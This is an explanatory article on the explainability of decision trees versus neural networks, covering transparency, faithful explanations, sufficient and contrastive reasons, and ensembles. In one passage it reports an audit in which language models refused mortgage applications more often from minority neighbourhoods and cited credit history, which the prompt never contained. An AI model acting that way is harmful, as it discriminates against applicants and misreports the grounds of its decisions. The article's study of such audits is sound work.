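# Explainability of decision trees and deep neural networks

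## What it means to give the reason for a model's decision

Explainability is the degree to which people can find out why a computer model produced a particular output. It matters most when the output affects somebody's life, as in decisions about loans, jobs or bail. Discussions of explainability often contrast decision trees, which sort each case by a series of simple questions, with deep neural networks, which put each case through a long sequence of arithmetic. The common view is that people can read the reasons for a decision off the tree but not off the network.

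Bostrom and Yudkowsky's *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* illustrates this view with a mortgage case. A bank uses a machine learning algorithm to recommend applications for approval. A rejected applicant sues for racial discrimination, and the bank replies that discrimination is impossible because the algorithm isn't given applicants' race. Yet the approval rate for black applicants has been dropping steadily. When the algorithm is tested on ten real applicants, rated equally qualified by a panel of human judges, it accepts the white applicants and rejects the black ones. If the algorithm is a complicated neural network, Bostrom and Yudkowsky write, it "may prove nearly impossible to understand why, or even how" this happens. If it is a decision tree, an auditor may be able to discover that it uses address information and so marks down people from very poor areas.

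Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026) have since run something close to this thought experiment in *Hidden in the Reasons*. They took 8,373 real mortgage applications that American lenders had refused and gave each one twice to four small language models, which are neural networks trained on text. They changed only the neighbourhood, from one with a large black, Hispanic or Asian population to a mostly white one of similar income in the same metropolitan area. Three of the four models refused applications significantly more often when they came from the first kind of neighbourhood. The widest gap was for Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York, with a refusal rate of 54.7%, against 34.0% for the mostly white ones. The prompt never gave the applicant's race, but it did give the minority share of the neighbourhood's population, a much more direct clue to race than an address. It also left out credit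 scores and savings, and this omission may have inflated the neighbourhood's influence.

Agarwal and colleagues traced the gap to the neighbourhood by changing part of the input and watching the output, without examining the networks' internals. An auditor of a neural network is therefore less helpless than the mortgage story suggests. But the test does not show how the neighbourhood figures led to a refusal, which an auditor could trace in a tree.

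### The two models and how training builds them

Decision trees and neural networks both start from input features, which are items of information such as an applicant's income. A decision tree tests a feature, and the result determines which test comes next, until the chain ends in an output such as "approve". A neural network consists of neurons arranged in layers. Each neuron multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function to the next layer. The largest networks have many billions of weights.

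Developers train both trees and networks by running an algorithm on past cases with known outcomes, such as old loans and whether the borrower repaid. For a tree, the algorithm picks questions that separate repaid loans from unpaid ones. For a network, it adjusts the weights little by little to reduce errors. The developers then add a decision rule, such as approving everyone whose predicted chance of repayment exceeds a threshold.

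Training of this kind aims only at correct predictions. Zachary Lipton gives an example in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (first released as a preprint in 2016). If basketballs are the only orange objects in a set of pictures, a classifier trained on those pictures might label every orange object a basketball. It would still score well on new pictures from the same source, so the score would not reveal the problem.

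### A small lending rule

Real models are too big to check by hand, so a toy one is useful. Suppose a lender looks at four yes-or-no facts about each applicant:

- N: there is no default on record
- I: the applicant has a steady income
- S: the applicant has savings
- G: the applicant has a guarantor, someone who promises to pay if the borrower does not

The lender approves if N and (I or (S and G)). That is, the applicant needs a clean record and either a steady income or both savings and a guarantor. Five of the sixteen possible combinations of facts lead to approval.

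Applicant A has all four features, written (1,1,1,1) in the order N, I, S, G. Applicant B lacks only the steady income, which gives (1,0,1,1). Both get the loan. B got it because of the clean record, the savings and the guarantor together, and would have been refused if any of the three had been missing. A's reason is harder to state because A qualifies in two ways. If we say that A got the loan because of the steady income, we have to explain why B got it without one.

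A small tree can carry out this rule and so can a small network, with identical answers for all sixteen combinations.

### Three senses of transparency

Lipton's complaint was that researchers called their models interpretable without saying what they meant. He separated three things that "transparent" can mean.

A model is **simulatable** if a person can take the input and the model's parameters and work through every calculation in reasonable time. The lending rule easily meets this standard. Whether a larger tree does depends on whether the person must work through the whole tree or only the path for one case, which may include just a few of the tree's many questions. Lipton concedes that "reasonable" is subjective, but human patience has limits, and by this standard a deep tree can be less transparent than a compact network. The definition is still in use. *Interpretable ML Under the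 Microscope* (2026), a comparison of interpretable methods, limits the depth of its standard trees to keep them simulatable.

**Decomposability** means that each input, parameter and calculation has a meaning that someone can put into words. A tree that tests whether a patient's diastolic blood pressure is over 150 qualifies, but one that tests whether "feature 212" is over 0.4 does not, although both trees may have the same shape. Even when the features have clear labels, a weight can be hard to interpret. In a linear model, which is a weighted sum of the features, the weight that ties vaccination to flu risk can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes features such as old age or weak immunity.

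**Algorithmic transparency** concerns the training procedure rather than the finished model. For linear models, mathematicians can prove that training arrives at a unique solution. Lipton wrote that the training procedures for deep networks clearly work, but that nobody understands how or can guarantee in advance that they will work on a new problem.

The auditor in the mortgage case depends mainly on decomposability. A question about addresses is written in words in the tree, so the auditor can find it without simulating the whole model or knowing how training chose it. The auditor still has to follow the rejected applicants through the tree to check that this question led to their rejection. In a large enough tree, the question could also be too hard to find. *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems*, a post from Yudkowsky's own organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute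 (MIRI), quotes the mortgage passage and raises this doubt about size. A logical system with 200 rules may be easier to read than a probabilistic network with 200 nodes, but the post leaves open whether that still holds at 100,000.

### Faithful explanations and plausible ones

If a model is not transparent, people can still ask for a post hoc explanation, which a separate method computes after training. It may be a sentence, a picture with the important regions highlighted, or a list of similar past cases. This approach lets developers keep an accurate but opaque model. Lipton adds that human explanations are also post hoc, since people may decide by one process and explain by another. The distinction between post hoc explanation and transparency is not entirely sharp, because some post hoc methods are designed to show what particular weights do.

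A post hoc explanation can be convincing and wrong. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its output. A text generator trained on human-written explanations will produce plausible explanations, but they are not guaranteed to be faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg worry about a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's actual reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind to give a judge in that position.

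American lenders must give specific reasons when they refuse credit, and in the mortgage audit Agarwal and colleagues had each model pick its reasons from the nine standard codes. One of the four models had extra training on financial text. Where it refused both versions of an application from a black neighbourhood in Georgia, its output listed credit history as a reason in 52.6% of the original versions and 45.9% of the versions with a white neighbourhood. Credit history is a sensible ground for refusing a mortgage, but the prompt contained none. The researchers stress the gap between the two figures, but the reason was equally baseless in both versions.

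People cannot tell whether an explanation matches the model by judging how good it sounds. As Jacovi and Goldberg point out, a person who could tell would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. An explanation can also be useful without matching the model. They imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People would do better with this system because the nicer-looking explanations would go with the correct answers, but they would learn nothing from the highlighting about how the model works.

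Testing for faithfulness is hard even in principle. Jacovi and Goldberg found that existing tests rested on a few unstated assumptions, one of which is that two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way. The lending rule shows that this assumption is false. One program could check A's record and then A's income, and approve the loan without checking anything else. Another could approve it after checking A's record, savings and guarantor, without looking at A's income. The programs make the same decision for every possible applicant, but a faithful account of A's approval mentions income only for the first program.

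Two of their warnings apply to trees as well as networks. The claim that a model is "inherently interpretable" has to be tested like any other. And since an explanation simplifies, it will be wrong about some inputs, so the sensible question is how faithful it is and for which cases. Six years on, researchers still use these terms and have not solved the problem. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes validating faithfulness as an open problem, because different tests rest on different assumptions and can give different results. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) applies the distinction between plausibility and faithfulness to written descriptions of a language model's internal processes. For example, readers may easily believe a description that has the model choosing a gentler way to break bad news, even if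 no such process took place inside it.

### Why this output, why this model, and was it right?

Even a completely faithful explanation would only explain why the model gave this output. People who ask for "the reason" often want to know instead why training produced a model that behaves this way, or whether the decision was justified.

Selbst and Barocas (2018), in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, argue that the law and the technical research have concentrated on models whose rules nobody can understand. The remedy for such models is a readable description of their rules. But a readable rule can still rest on a statistical pattern that fits no one's intuition. To judge such a rule, one has to know how the developers built the model, including the options they considered and dropped, and the finished model contains no record of this.

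Lipton gives a medical example of the difference. A model that predicted deaths from pneumonia gave patients a lower risk if they also had asthma. Reading the model reveals this rule but not the reason for it, which was presumably that asthmatic patients had received more aggressive treatment. If a hospital used the model to decide who needed urgent care, those patients could lose the treatment that had made them look safe. Similarly, the bank's tree would contain the same question about addresses whether borrowers from poor areas had defaulted more often in the training data or the data recorded the choices of loan officers who had turned such people away.

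Whether a decision was justified depends on norms, and some writers think justification is all an applicant should care about. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, observes that people expect a judge to give the facts, the law and an argument that connects them, not to report which neurons fired. He thinks a lender owes a credit applicant the same. He is right that a list of weights is useless to most borrowers, but his standard alone would let a bank write an excellent justification for a refusal that its model had based on an address. Lipton notes that people already do this, citing evidence that "leadership" and "originality", when given as reasons for admissions decisions, often disguise racial or gender discrimination.

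Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, reserve the word "justification" for the question of whether anyone should use the model at all. An individual applicant usually wants either recourse, which is advice on how to get approved next time, or grounds to demand that the lender revoke the decision. An explanation that gives recourse may not give such grounds. Suppose an applicant to the toy lender has a clean record, a guarantor and savings, but no steady income, and a clerk forgot to enter the savings. The lender refuses and explains that a steady income would have changed the result. The explanation is true and gives the applicant usable advice, but it doesn't reveal the clerk's mistake.

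Whether a model's decision is justified can change even when the model does not. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (2025), an audit of an American online lender, looked for disparate impact, which in loan pricing means gaps between groups that differences in credit risk do not explain. A federal rule that took effect in July 2026 removes disparate impact from the regulation that implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, according to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026), though the law firm adds that courts may not agree. Two organisations have sued over the rule, as Rouzer (2026) announced on behalf of their lawyers in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*. Fair lending law also forbids disparate treatment, which *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* describes as lending decisions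 intentionally based on a protected characteristic such as race. Under the new rule, the bank's justification in the mortgage case could depend largely on whether somebody chose addresses to stand in for race, which an auditor might not learn even by reading every question in the tree.

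## How a decision tree decides and which reason its path gives

In a decision tree, the first question is the root, and the end points, which hold the outputs, are the leaves.

The standard algorithms for building trees from data date from the 1980s and early 1990s. The statistician Leo Breiman and three co-authors published CART (short for *Classification and Regression Trees*) in 1984, and the computer scientist Ross Quinlan developed ID3 and its successor, C4.5. All three work from the top down. They start with all the training cases at the root, try every possible question and keep the one that best separates the outcomes. They then repeat the search within each resulting group.

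### How training picks the questions

To compare questions, an algorithm needs a number for how mixed a group of cases is. CART usually uses the Gini impurity. If the outcomes in a group occur in proportions p₁, p₂ and so on, then

Gini impurity = 1 − (p₁² + p₂² + …)

This is the chance that two random draws from the group have different outcomes. It is 0 when all the cases have the same outcome and 0.5 when two outcomes are equally common. ID3 and C4.5 use entropy instead:

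Entropy = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

Entropy is also 0 for a group with a single outcome, and it is 1 for an even mix of two. With either measure, a question's score is the impurity of the group before the question minus the size-weighted average impurity of the groups after it. C4.5 adds a correction for questions with many possible answers. A question about the account number, for instance, would put each borrower in their own pure group but be useless for new borrowers.

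This example uses ten made-up loans, each described by the four facts from the toy lending rule: N (no default on record), I (a steady income), S (savings) and G (a guarantor). A 1 means the fact holds.

| Loan | N | I | S | G | Repaid? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | yes |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | yes |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | yes |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | yes |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | yes |
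| 6 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | no |
| 7 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | no |
| 8 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | no |
| 9 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | no |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | no |

Half of the borrowers repaid, so the Gini impurity at the root is 0.5. Suppose the first question is about N. Seven borrowers had a clean record and five of them repaid, which gives an impurity of 1 − ((5/7)² + (2/7)²), or about 0.408. None of the other three repaid, so their impurity is 0. The weighted average is 0.7 × 0.408 + 0.3 × 0, or about 0.286, so the question lowers the impurity by 0.214. A question about I lowers it by only 0.083. Questions about S and G don't lower it, because half of the borrowers with savings repaid and so did half of those without, and the same is true of borrowers with and without a guarantor. Entropy gives the same ranking, with gains of 0.396 for N, 0.125 for I and 0 for the other two.

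The algorithm therefore puts N at the root. The branch for borrowers with a past default ends in a leaf, since none of them repaid. Among the other seven, I is the best question, because all four borrowers with a steady income repaid. S and G tie on the remaining loans, 5, 6 and 7. If the algorithm picks S, it then needs G to separate loan 5 from loan 6. The finished tree tests N, I, S and G in that order. If the lender approves everyone who reaches a leaf of repaid loans, the tree applies exactly the toy lending rule.

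This search is greedy, meaning that it takes the best question at each step and never goes back. S and G show its weakness, because together they decide whether somebody without a steady income repays, but each looks useless at the root. The alternative is to search for the best tree as a whole, which is NP-hard, so every known method can take impractically long on large problems. In one test on synthetic data in *Optimal or Greedy Decision Trees?* (2024), both CART and optimal trees reached 100% accuracy with more than 1,000 training cases, but CART plateaued at 98% when its depth was limited.

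An algorithm also has to know when to stop. It can stop when a group has only one outcome, when no question improves the score, or when the tree reaches a preset depth. CART first grows a large tree and then prunes it by minimising

error rate + α × number of leaves

where α is the price of a leaf. In the example, cutting off the questions about S and G would misclassify one loan in ten (loan 5) and save two leaves. CART would make the cut if α were above 0.05. Applicant B, who has a clean record, savings and a guarantor but no steady income, would then be refused a loan that the unpruned tree grants. Nothing about B or the ten loans would have changed. Only the price of a leaf would be different, and the pruned tree contains no trace of it.

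### The tree as a list of rules

Each path from the root to a leaf is a conjunction, a set of conditions that all have to hold. The unpruned tree has five leaves and so amounts to five rules:

1. A default on record: refuse.
2. No default, steady income: approve.
3. No default, no steady income, no savings: refuse.
4. No default, no steady income, savings, no guarantor: refuse.
5. No default, no steady income, savings, guarantor: approve.

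Every applicant meets the conditions of exactly one rule, and those conditions guarantee the output. This is the main reason trees have a reputation for clarity. Breiman wrote in 2001 that "on interpretability, trees rate an A+", and *Efficient & Correct Predictive Equivalence for Decision Trees* (2025) quotes this line as typical of a long-standing view.

For applicant A, who has all four facts, the path is rule 2, "no default, steady income". It works well as a reason because both conditions support approving the loan. B's path is rule 5, which includes "no steady income". The tree tested that condition and it is true of B, but it is not a reason to approve anyone. B would also have got the loan with a steady income.

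Refusals have the same problem. Applicant C is the one whose savings a clerk forgot to enter. On paper, C has a clean record and a guarantor but neither a steady income nor savings, so rule 3 applies. A letter that copied the path would list the clean record among the grounds for refusal.

### Sufficient reasons and contrastive explanations

Logic offers a way to separate the conditions that matter from those that were merely on the route. Write f for the function the model computes, v for the case and X for a set of features. X is sufficient for the output if

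for every possible case x: if x agrees with v on all the features in X, then f(x) = f(v).

A *sufficient reason* is a sufficient set that loses the guarantee if any one feature is removed. It is also called an "abductive explanation" or "prime implicant explanation". It explains why the model gave this output.

A *contrastive explanation* answers the question of why the model didn't give a different one. It is a set of features Y such that

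for at least one possible case x: x agrees with v on all the features outside Y, and f(x) ≠ f(v),

and no smaller part of Y has this property. In other words, changing these facts can change the output, and leaving any of them alone would spoil the effect.

The table applies both definitions to the toy lender. Applicant D is new, has a default on record, and has none of the other three advantages.

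| Applicant | Output | Path | Sufficient reasons | Contrastive explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | approve | N, I | {N, I} and {N, S, G} | {N}, {I, S}, {I, G} |
| B | approve | N, no I, S, G | {N, S, G} | {N}, {S}, {G} |
| C | refuse | N, no I, no S | {no I, no S} | {I}, {S} |
| D | refuse | no N | {no N}, {no I, no S}, {no I, no G} | {N, I}, {N, S, G} |

D's path contains a single condition, the default, and that condition is sufficient for the refusal. But D might wrongly conclude that a clean record would have secured the loan. The contrastive explanations show that D also needs either a steady income or both savings and a guarantor. C's list includes savings, which could alert C to the clerk's mistake.

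Every sufficient reason for a case shares at least one feature with every contrastive explanation for it. If some pair shared none, the output could change while the reason stayed fixed, which contradicts the definition of a sufficient reason. The sufficient reasons are the minimal sets that overlap with every contrastive explanation, and the contrastive explanations are the minimal sets that overlap with every sufficient reason. In A's row, the contrastive explanations are {N}, {I, S} and {I, G}, so a sufficient reason must contain N and either I or both S and G.

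Changing part of a sufficient reason does not always change the output. {N, I} is a sufficient reason for A, yet A would still get the loan after losing the steady income, because of the savings and the guarantor. *Formally Explaining Decision Tree Models with Answer Set Programming* (2026) gives the same definition of a sufficient reason but adds that changing any part of it changes the output, which is true for B but not for A.

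### Why better trees do not solve the problem

B's path is odd even though the tree is as small as possible. The lending rule depends on four features, so any tree for it needs at least four questions, and this one has exactly four. Three of its five paths still contain conditions that the reason doesn't need.

Changing the order of the questions would not help either. An applicant whose only advantages are a clean record and a steady income has just one sufficient reason for approval, {N, I}. B also has just one, {N, S, G}. A tree without superfluous conditions would need a separate path for each reason. A satisfies both sets of conditions and would have to follow both paths, but an applicant can follow only one. So every tree for this rule has superfluous conditions on at least one path.

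*On Explaining Decision Trees* (Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva, 2020) showed that the gap between path and reason can grow without limit. *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees* (Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva, 2022) has an especially simple example. Suppose a lender refuses everyone with at least one of twenty warning signs. Whatever the order of the questions, the tree must keep asking as long as the answers are "no". An applicant who has only the last sign on the list therefore gets a path with twenty conditions, nineteen of them for absent signs, although the one sign that is present is a sufficient reason for the refusal. With m signs, the path is m times as long as the reason.

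The 2022 paper also proves that a tree has no such redundancy only if every path is a sufficient reason. This is possible for some functions, such as "approve if exactly one of N and I holds", but the paper describes it as extremely unlikely for trees learned from real data.

### Dropping the conditions that do not matter

Fortunately, it is easy to shorten a path afterwards. The method of Izza and colleagues looks at the leaves with the opposite output and checks what keeps the case away from them. B could be refused under rules 1, 3 or 4:

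- Rule 1 requires a default, and B's clean record (N) rules that out.
- Rule 3 requires a lack of savings, and S rules that out.
- Rule 4 requires the lack of a guarantor, and G rules that out.

A set of B's facts guarantees approval if it blocks all three rules. The algorithm goes through the conditions on B's path one at a time, letting each condition's feature take any value. If this opens a route to a refusal, the algorithm puts the condition back. Otherwise it drops the condition and leaves that feature open for the rest of the procedure. The algorithm keeps N because dropping it would open rule 1. It then drops "no steady income", which doesn't open a route to a refusal. S and G have to stay, so the result is {N, S, G}.

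Each check takes at most one pass through the tree, so the total work is at most proportional to the size of the tree times the number of features. This is polynomial time, and in practice it takes a fraction of a second. Izza and colleagues report that, for trees from one of the programs they tested, cleaning up a tree took 0.06 seconds on average, compared with 70 seconds for training it.

The reason the algorithm finds can depend on which fact it tries to drop first. Suppose it considers all four of A's facts. If it starts with I, it can drop that fact because N, S and G still rule out every refusal, and it ends with {N, S, G}. If it starts with S, it can drop S and then G, and it ends with {N, I}. In the 2022 paper, Izza and colleagues avoid some of this ambiguity by considering only features on the path, which for A leaves {N, I}. They argue that such a reason covers everyone in the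 same leaf. {N, I} explains the approval of all applicants with a clean record and a steady income, while {N, S, G} explains it only for those who also have savings and a guarantor. However, A never learns about the second way of qualifying.

### How much redundancy real trees contain

Izza and colleagues measured how common the problem is by training trees on 80 public datasets with two programs. Interpretable AI, which its makers designed to produce readable trees, was limited to a depth of six. The older Incremental Tree Induction (ITI) could grow deeper trees but pruned them. On average, 32.1% of the paths in the Interpretable AI trees and 46.9% of those in the ITI trees contained at least one superfluous condition.

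For a lending dataset, Interpretable AI produced a tree with 23 paths, 73% of which were redundant. On average, about a quarter of the conditions on those redundant paths were superfluous, and on the worst path half were. The ITI tree for the same data had 254 paths, 69% of them redundant, and three quarters of the conditions on its worst path were superfluous. Trees for other datasets had much less redundancy. For example, none of the 61 paths in the Interpretable AI tree for handwritten digits was redundant.

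The paper also reports how much of the feature space the redundant paths cover, with averages of 20.1% and 37.7% for the two programs and a maximum of 98%. These figures count every possible combination of feature values equally, including combinations that no real applicant has, so they don't measure how many people would receive an explanation with unnecessary conditions.

Even carefully optimised trees have redundant paths. In the 2022 paper, Izza and colleagues examined published examples from tools that search for the best small tree and found that between 55% and 75% of the paths were redundant. One tree for tic-tac-toe positions has a path with five conditions where two are enough. In another tree, which predicts whether defendants will reoffend, the path for a 20-year-old with two prior offences includes a condition about juvenile crimes that has no effect on the prediction. The researchers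 also collected 24 example trees from textbooks and papers, some decades old, and every one had at least one redundant path.

The researchers report greater redundancy in deep trees. One path in a tree for thyroid data has 40 conditions, although five or six features are enough to fix the output. The researchers conclude that superfluous features can outnumber the necessary ones by more than seven to one, but this ratio seems to count conditions as if they were features. Their table lists paths of 16 conditions for a dataset with only 12 features, so some paths must test the same feature more than once, perhaps checking whether age is over 30 and then whether it is over 45. This repetition accounts for part of the apparent redundancy.

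Izza and colleagues argue that decision trees should not be called interpretable if that means giving short explanations. *ReasonX* (2026), which describes a tool for querying trees, points out that this argument rests on the assumption that shorter is better. The objection is partly right for shallow trees, where removing one or two conditions out of six saves the reader little work. But a superfluous condition can do more serious harm by pointing in the wrong direction, as "no steady income" does for B, and this can happen on a path of any length.

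### Billions of reasons for a single decision

A has two sufficient reasons. Darwiche and Hirth's *On The Reasons Behind Decisions* (2020) contains an even smaller example, which can be drawn as a tree that first tests Z. If Z holds, the output is positive whenever X holds. If Z doesn't hold, the output is positive whenever Y holds. For a case with all three facts, {X, Z} is a sufficient reason. So is {X, Y}, because X and Y together make the output positive whether or not Z holds.

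Larger trees repeat this pattern at every level. Suppose a question divides a tree into two branches that test different features, that both branches would approve a given case, and that the case has r sufficient reasons in each. Then r of the whole tree's sufficient reasons combine the answer to the question with a reason from the branch the case takes. Another r² omit the answer and combine one reason from each branch, for a total of r + r². A tree with one question gives one reason, and adding further levels gives 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then 3,263,442. So a tree that asks each applicant only six questions, drawn from 63 features, can give more than three million sufficient reasons for one approval.

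Audemard, Bellart and colleagues (2021) proved in *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees* that this exponential growth can occur even in shallow trees. They also trained CART trees of unlimited depth on 90 datasets and counted the sufficient reasons. One image of a handwritten digit had 482,185,073,664 of them. The paper shows two of these reasons, which consist of largely different pixels. The table gives the median results for four of the datasets.

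| Dataset | Sufficient reasons | Contrastive explanations | Facts in at least one sufficient reason | Facts in every sufficient reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS (criminal records) | 16 | 13 | 16 | 3 |
| Recidivism | 10,387 | 54 | 60 | 6 |
| Handwritten 4s and 9s | 7,392,384 | 61 | 91 | 9 |
| Lending | 459,258,918,095,775 | 157 | 226 | 8 |

The lending figure is probably inflated. Audemard and colleagues turn numerical features into yes-or-no facts, so "income over 30,000" and "income over 40,000" count as two features. The trees for the lending data use more than a thousand such features on average. If an analysis treats them as independent, it includes impossible applicants who earn more than 40,000 but not more than 30,000. Darwiche and Ji (2022), in *On the Computation of Necessary and Sufficient Explanations*, avoid this by dividing each numerical feature into intervals, of which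 exactly one applies to each person. That should reduce the count, but it wouldn't remove the exponential growth, which also occurs with independent features.

The number of contrastive explanations stays manageable because each comes from a particular leaf. To list them, a program visits every leaf with a different output and collects the facts about the case that contradict the path to it. It then discards any set that contains a smaller one. For A, the three refusal leaves give {N}, {I, S} and {I, G}. Darwiche and Ji prove that there are never more contrastive explanations than leaves with a different output. The procedure takes polynomial time for any tree, whereas a complete list of sufficient reasons may be too long for any computer to write down.

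### Which of the many reasons is "the" reason?

If a decision has trillions of sufficient reasons, whoever explains it has to choose among them, and may choose one that suits their own interests. D's refusal, for example, has three sufficient reasons, and the lender can truthfully cite the default without mentioning the others. If the tree also refused everyone from certain addresses, and D lived at one of them, the default would still be a sufficient reason. The lender could still cite it truthfully, and D would not learn that the address was also enough for a refusal.

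The path records what the program actually did, but it depends on the order of the tests, so it is not a neutral way to choose a reason. A second tree for the lending rule could test N, then S and G, and test income only if the savings or the guarantor is missing. A's path would then be "no default, savings, guarantor". Neither tree's path describes everything that qualifies A. The set of sufficient reasons is the same for both trees because it depends only on which applicants they approve.

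*Leveraging Predictive Equivalence in Decision Trees* (2025) uses this fact to rewrite a tree as a minimal, unordered list of rules without superfluous conditions. For the toy lender, the rules for approval would be "N and I" and "N and S and G". Unlike the paths of a tree, these rules can overlap, so A can satisfy both. The rewritten model also handles missing data better. If the lender knows that an applicant has a clean record and a steady income but doesn't know about their savings, the second tree can't get past its question about savings, while the first rule is enough to approve them.

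*ReasonX* objects to sufficient reasons because their definition assumes a complete case, and some facts may be missing. If the unknown facts could change the decision, there is no settled output to explain. This is the case for an applicant who has a clean record and a guarantor but no steady income, and whose savings are unknown. The method gives no reason here, but that is hardly a defect, since the lender can't yet make the decision.

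Another option is to choose the shortest reason. For A, that is {N, I}, which is easy to grasp. Finding the shortest reason is NP-hard even for trees, though Audemard and colleagues' searches usually succeeded. Reasons can also tie for shortest. In the lending data, the median case had three tied reasons and one case had 192. Different reasons for the same decision don't have to be similar, either. *ExplAIner* (2026) constructs a tree and a case with exactly two sufficient reasons, which share no features. If both are the same length, preferring the shortest doesn't settle which to give.

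A looser standard could make reasons shorter still. *On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees* (2022) studies sets of facts that lead to the output with at least a given probability, instead of always. For A, a clean record and savings lead to approval in three of the four combinations of the remaining facts, so they would meet a 75% standard. But a lender who gave A these two facts as the reason would omit that some other people with both are refused. The looser standard also makes the computation harder, because the simple method of dropping conditions one by one no longer works.

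One can combine all the sufficient reasons into a single formula instead of choosing among them. Darwiche and Hirth call this formula the complete reason. For A it is "N and (I or (S and G))", which is the lending rule itself, and for B it is "N and S and G". The formula can be short even when the list of reasons is very long, and Darwiche and Ji show how to read it directly off a tree. But its length can grow in proportion to the tree. The lending trees of Audemard and colleagues averaged about 2,600 nodes, and a formula about that long would be of little use to a borrower.

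People often don't need the complete reason. An auditor, for example, may only want to know whether one fact was decisive. Darwiche and Ji give the example of Luna, who applies to an academic programme. She passed the entrance exam, has good grades and work experience, has applied before and comes from a rich hometown. The model admits her, and all four sufficient reasons for the decision include the rich hometown. With yes-or-no facts, this means that changing the hometown alone would have reversed the decision, so Darwiche and Ji call it biased. An auditor can test for this without listing the reasons, by changing that one fact and running the case through the tree again.

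A refused applicant usually wants to know what would have to change, and contrastive explanations answer that more directly. But when a feature has more than two values, they identify that it has to change without specifying its new value. Another applicant in the paper by Darwiche and Ji has a low test score and a medium grade average and has failed both the essay and the interview. One contrastive explanation consists of the grades and the essay. With a pass on the essay, the applicant would be admitted if the grades rose to "high" but not if they fell to "low". Useful advice therefore has to include the new values.

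In the mortgage case, the auditor should therefore ask two questions about each rejected applicant. The first is whether a different address alone would have led to approval. If so, the address appears in every sufficient reason for the rejection, and the bank cannot give an honest reason without it. If not, the address may still appear in some sufficient reasons, but the bank could defend the rejection with one that leaves it out. So the auditor should also ask whether the address appears in any sufficient reason. Audemard and colleagues show that a program can answer this second question for a decision tree in polynomial time, even when there are trillions of sufficient reasons.

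## When trees become too large to read, and how accurate small ones are

A program can query a tree with thousands of leaves in a fraction of a second, but a person has to read it. Each extra level of questions can double the number of leaves, so a tree six levels deep has at most 64 leaves and one 20 levels deep can have more than a million. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* limits its trees to six levels because deeper trees typically have hundreds or thousands of nodes.

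Reading only the path for one case is much easier, since even the tree with a million leaves needs at most 20 answers. But 20 conditions are still well above the five to nine that *Improving the Validity of Decision Trees as Explanations* (2023) uses as the limit of what people can take in. In that paper's comparison, CART trees allowed up to 20 levels were less accurate than those limited to four. However, the researchers did not prune the trees, and pruning would probably have helped the deep ones most.

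A small tree can also be unreadable if its inputs mean nothing to people. A standard collection of handwritten digits stores each image as 784 pixels, so a tree for these images has to test, for example, whether pixel 406 is brighter than a threshold. The path may be short and exact, but a reader can't tell from it what makes the digit a 4 rather than a 9.

### Ensembles add up hundreds of paths

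Developers usually give up a readable tree for the sake of accuracy. They replace it with an ensemble, which combines the outputs of many trees. In a random forest, the training algorithm grows each tree on a random sample of the cases, considers only a random selection of features for each question, and lets the finished trees vote. In gradient boosting, it grows the trees one after another, and each new tree is meant to correct the errors that the earlier ones have left. The result is a sum:

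score = starting value + output of tree 1 + output of tree 2 + …

Breiman gave single trees an A+ for interpretability but only a B for prediction. He gave random forests, which he invented, an A+ for prediction and an F for interpretability.

XGBoost, a popular program for gradient boosting, grows 100 trees of up to six levels by default. A prediction for one applicant therefore uses 100 paths with up to 600 conditions in total, and the whole model can have up to 6,400 leaves. CatBoost, also popular, grows 1,000 trees of six levels by default, so a prediction for one applicant can use up to 6,000 conditions.

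The number of conditions is only part of the problem, because in an ensemble no single path may determine the decision. The toy lending rule (a clean record, plus either a steady income or both savings and a guarantor) also works as an ensemble of four trees with one question each. The first tree adds 3 points for a clean record, the second adds 2 for a steady income, and the other two add 1 each for savings and a guarantor. The lender approves anyone with at least 5 points. Applicant A, who has everything, gets 7 points, and applicant B, who lacks only a steady income, gets 5. In a single tree, B would follow one path that guarantees the loan, but in the ensemble B follows four paths and is approved only because their points add up to 5.

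This ensemble is still easy to read because each tree tests one feature, so the whole model fits on a scorecard. Explainable boosting machines (EBMs) apply the same idea on a larger scale. Most of their trees test a single feature, and the trees for income add up to one curve showing how many points each income is worth. In an ordinary boosted model, one tree can mix six features. The points for a steady income then depend on the applicant's other answers, in a different way in each tree.

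### Smaller trees do not make an ensemble easier to explain

*What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2025) compares how much computation it takes to explain a single tree and an ensemble of trees. The table gives four of the paper's five tasks. "Fast" means polynomial time.

| Task | One tree | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Check whether a set of facts guarantees the output | fast | coNP-complete |
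| Find the smallest contrastive explanation | fast | NP-complete |
| Find the smallest sufficient reason | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Count how many completions of a set of facts keep the output | fast | #P-complete |

For the tasks in the right-hand column, every known method can take exponential time. Computer scientists believe that the Σ₂ᵖ-complete task would stay hard even for a program that could solve any NP problem instantly.

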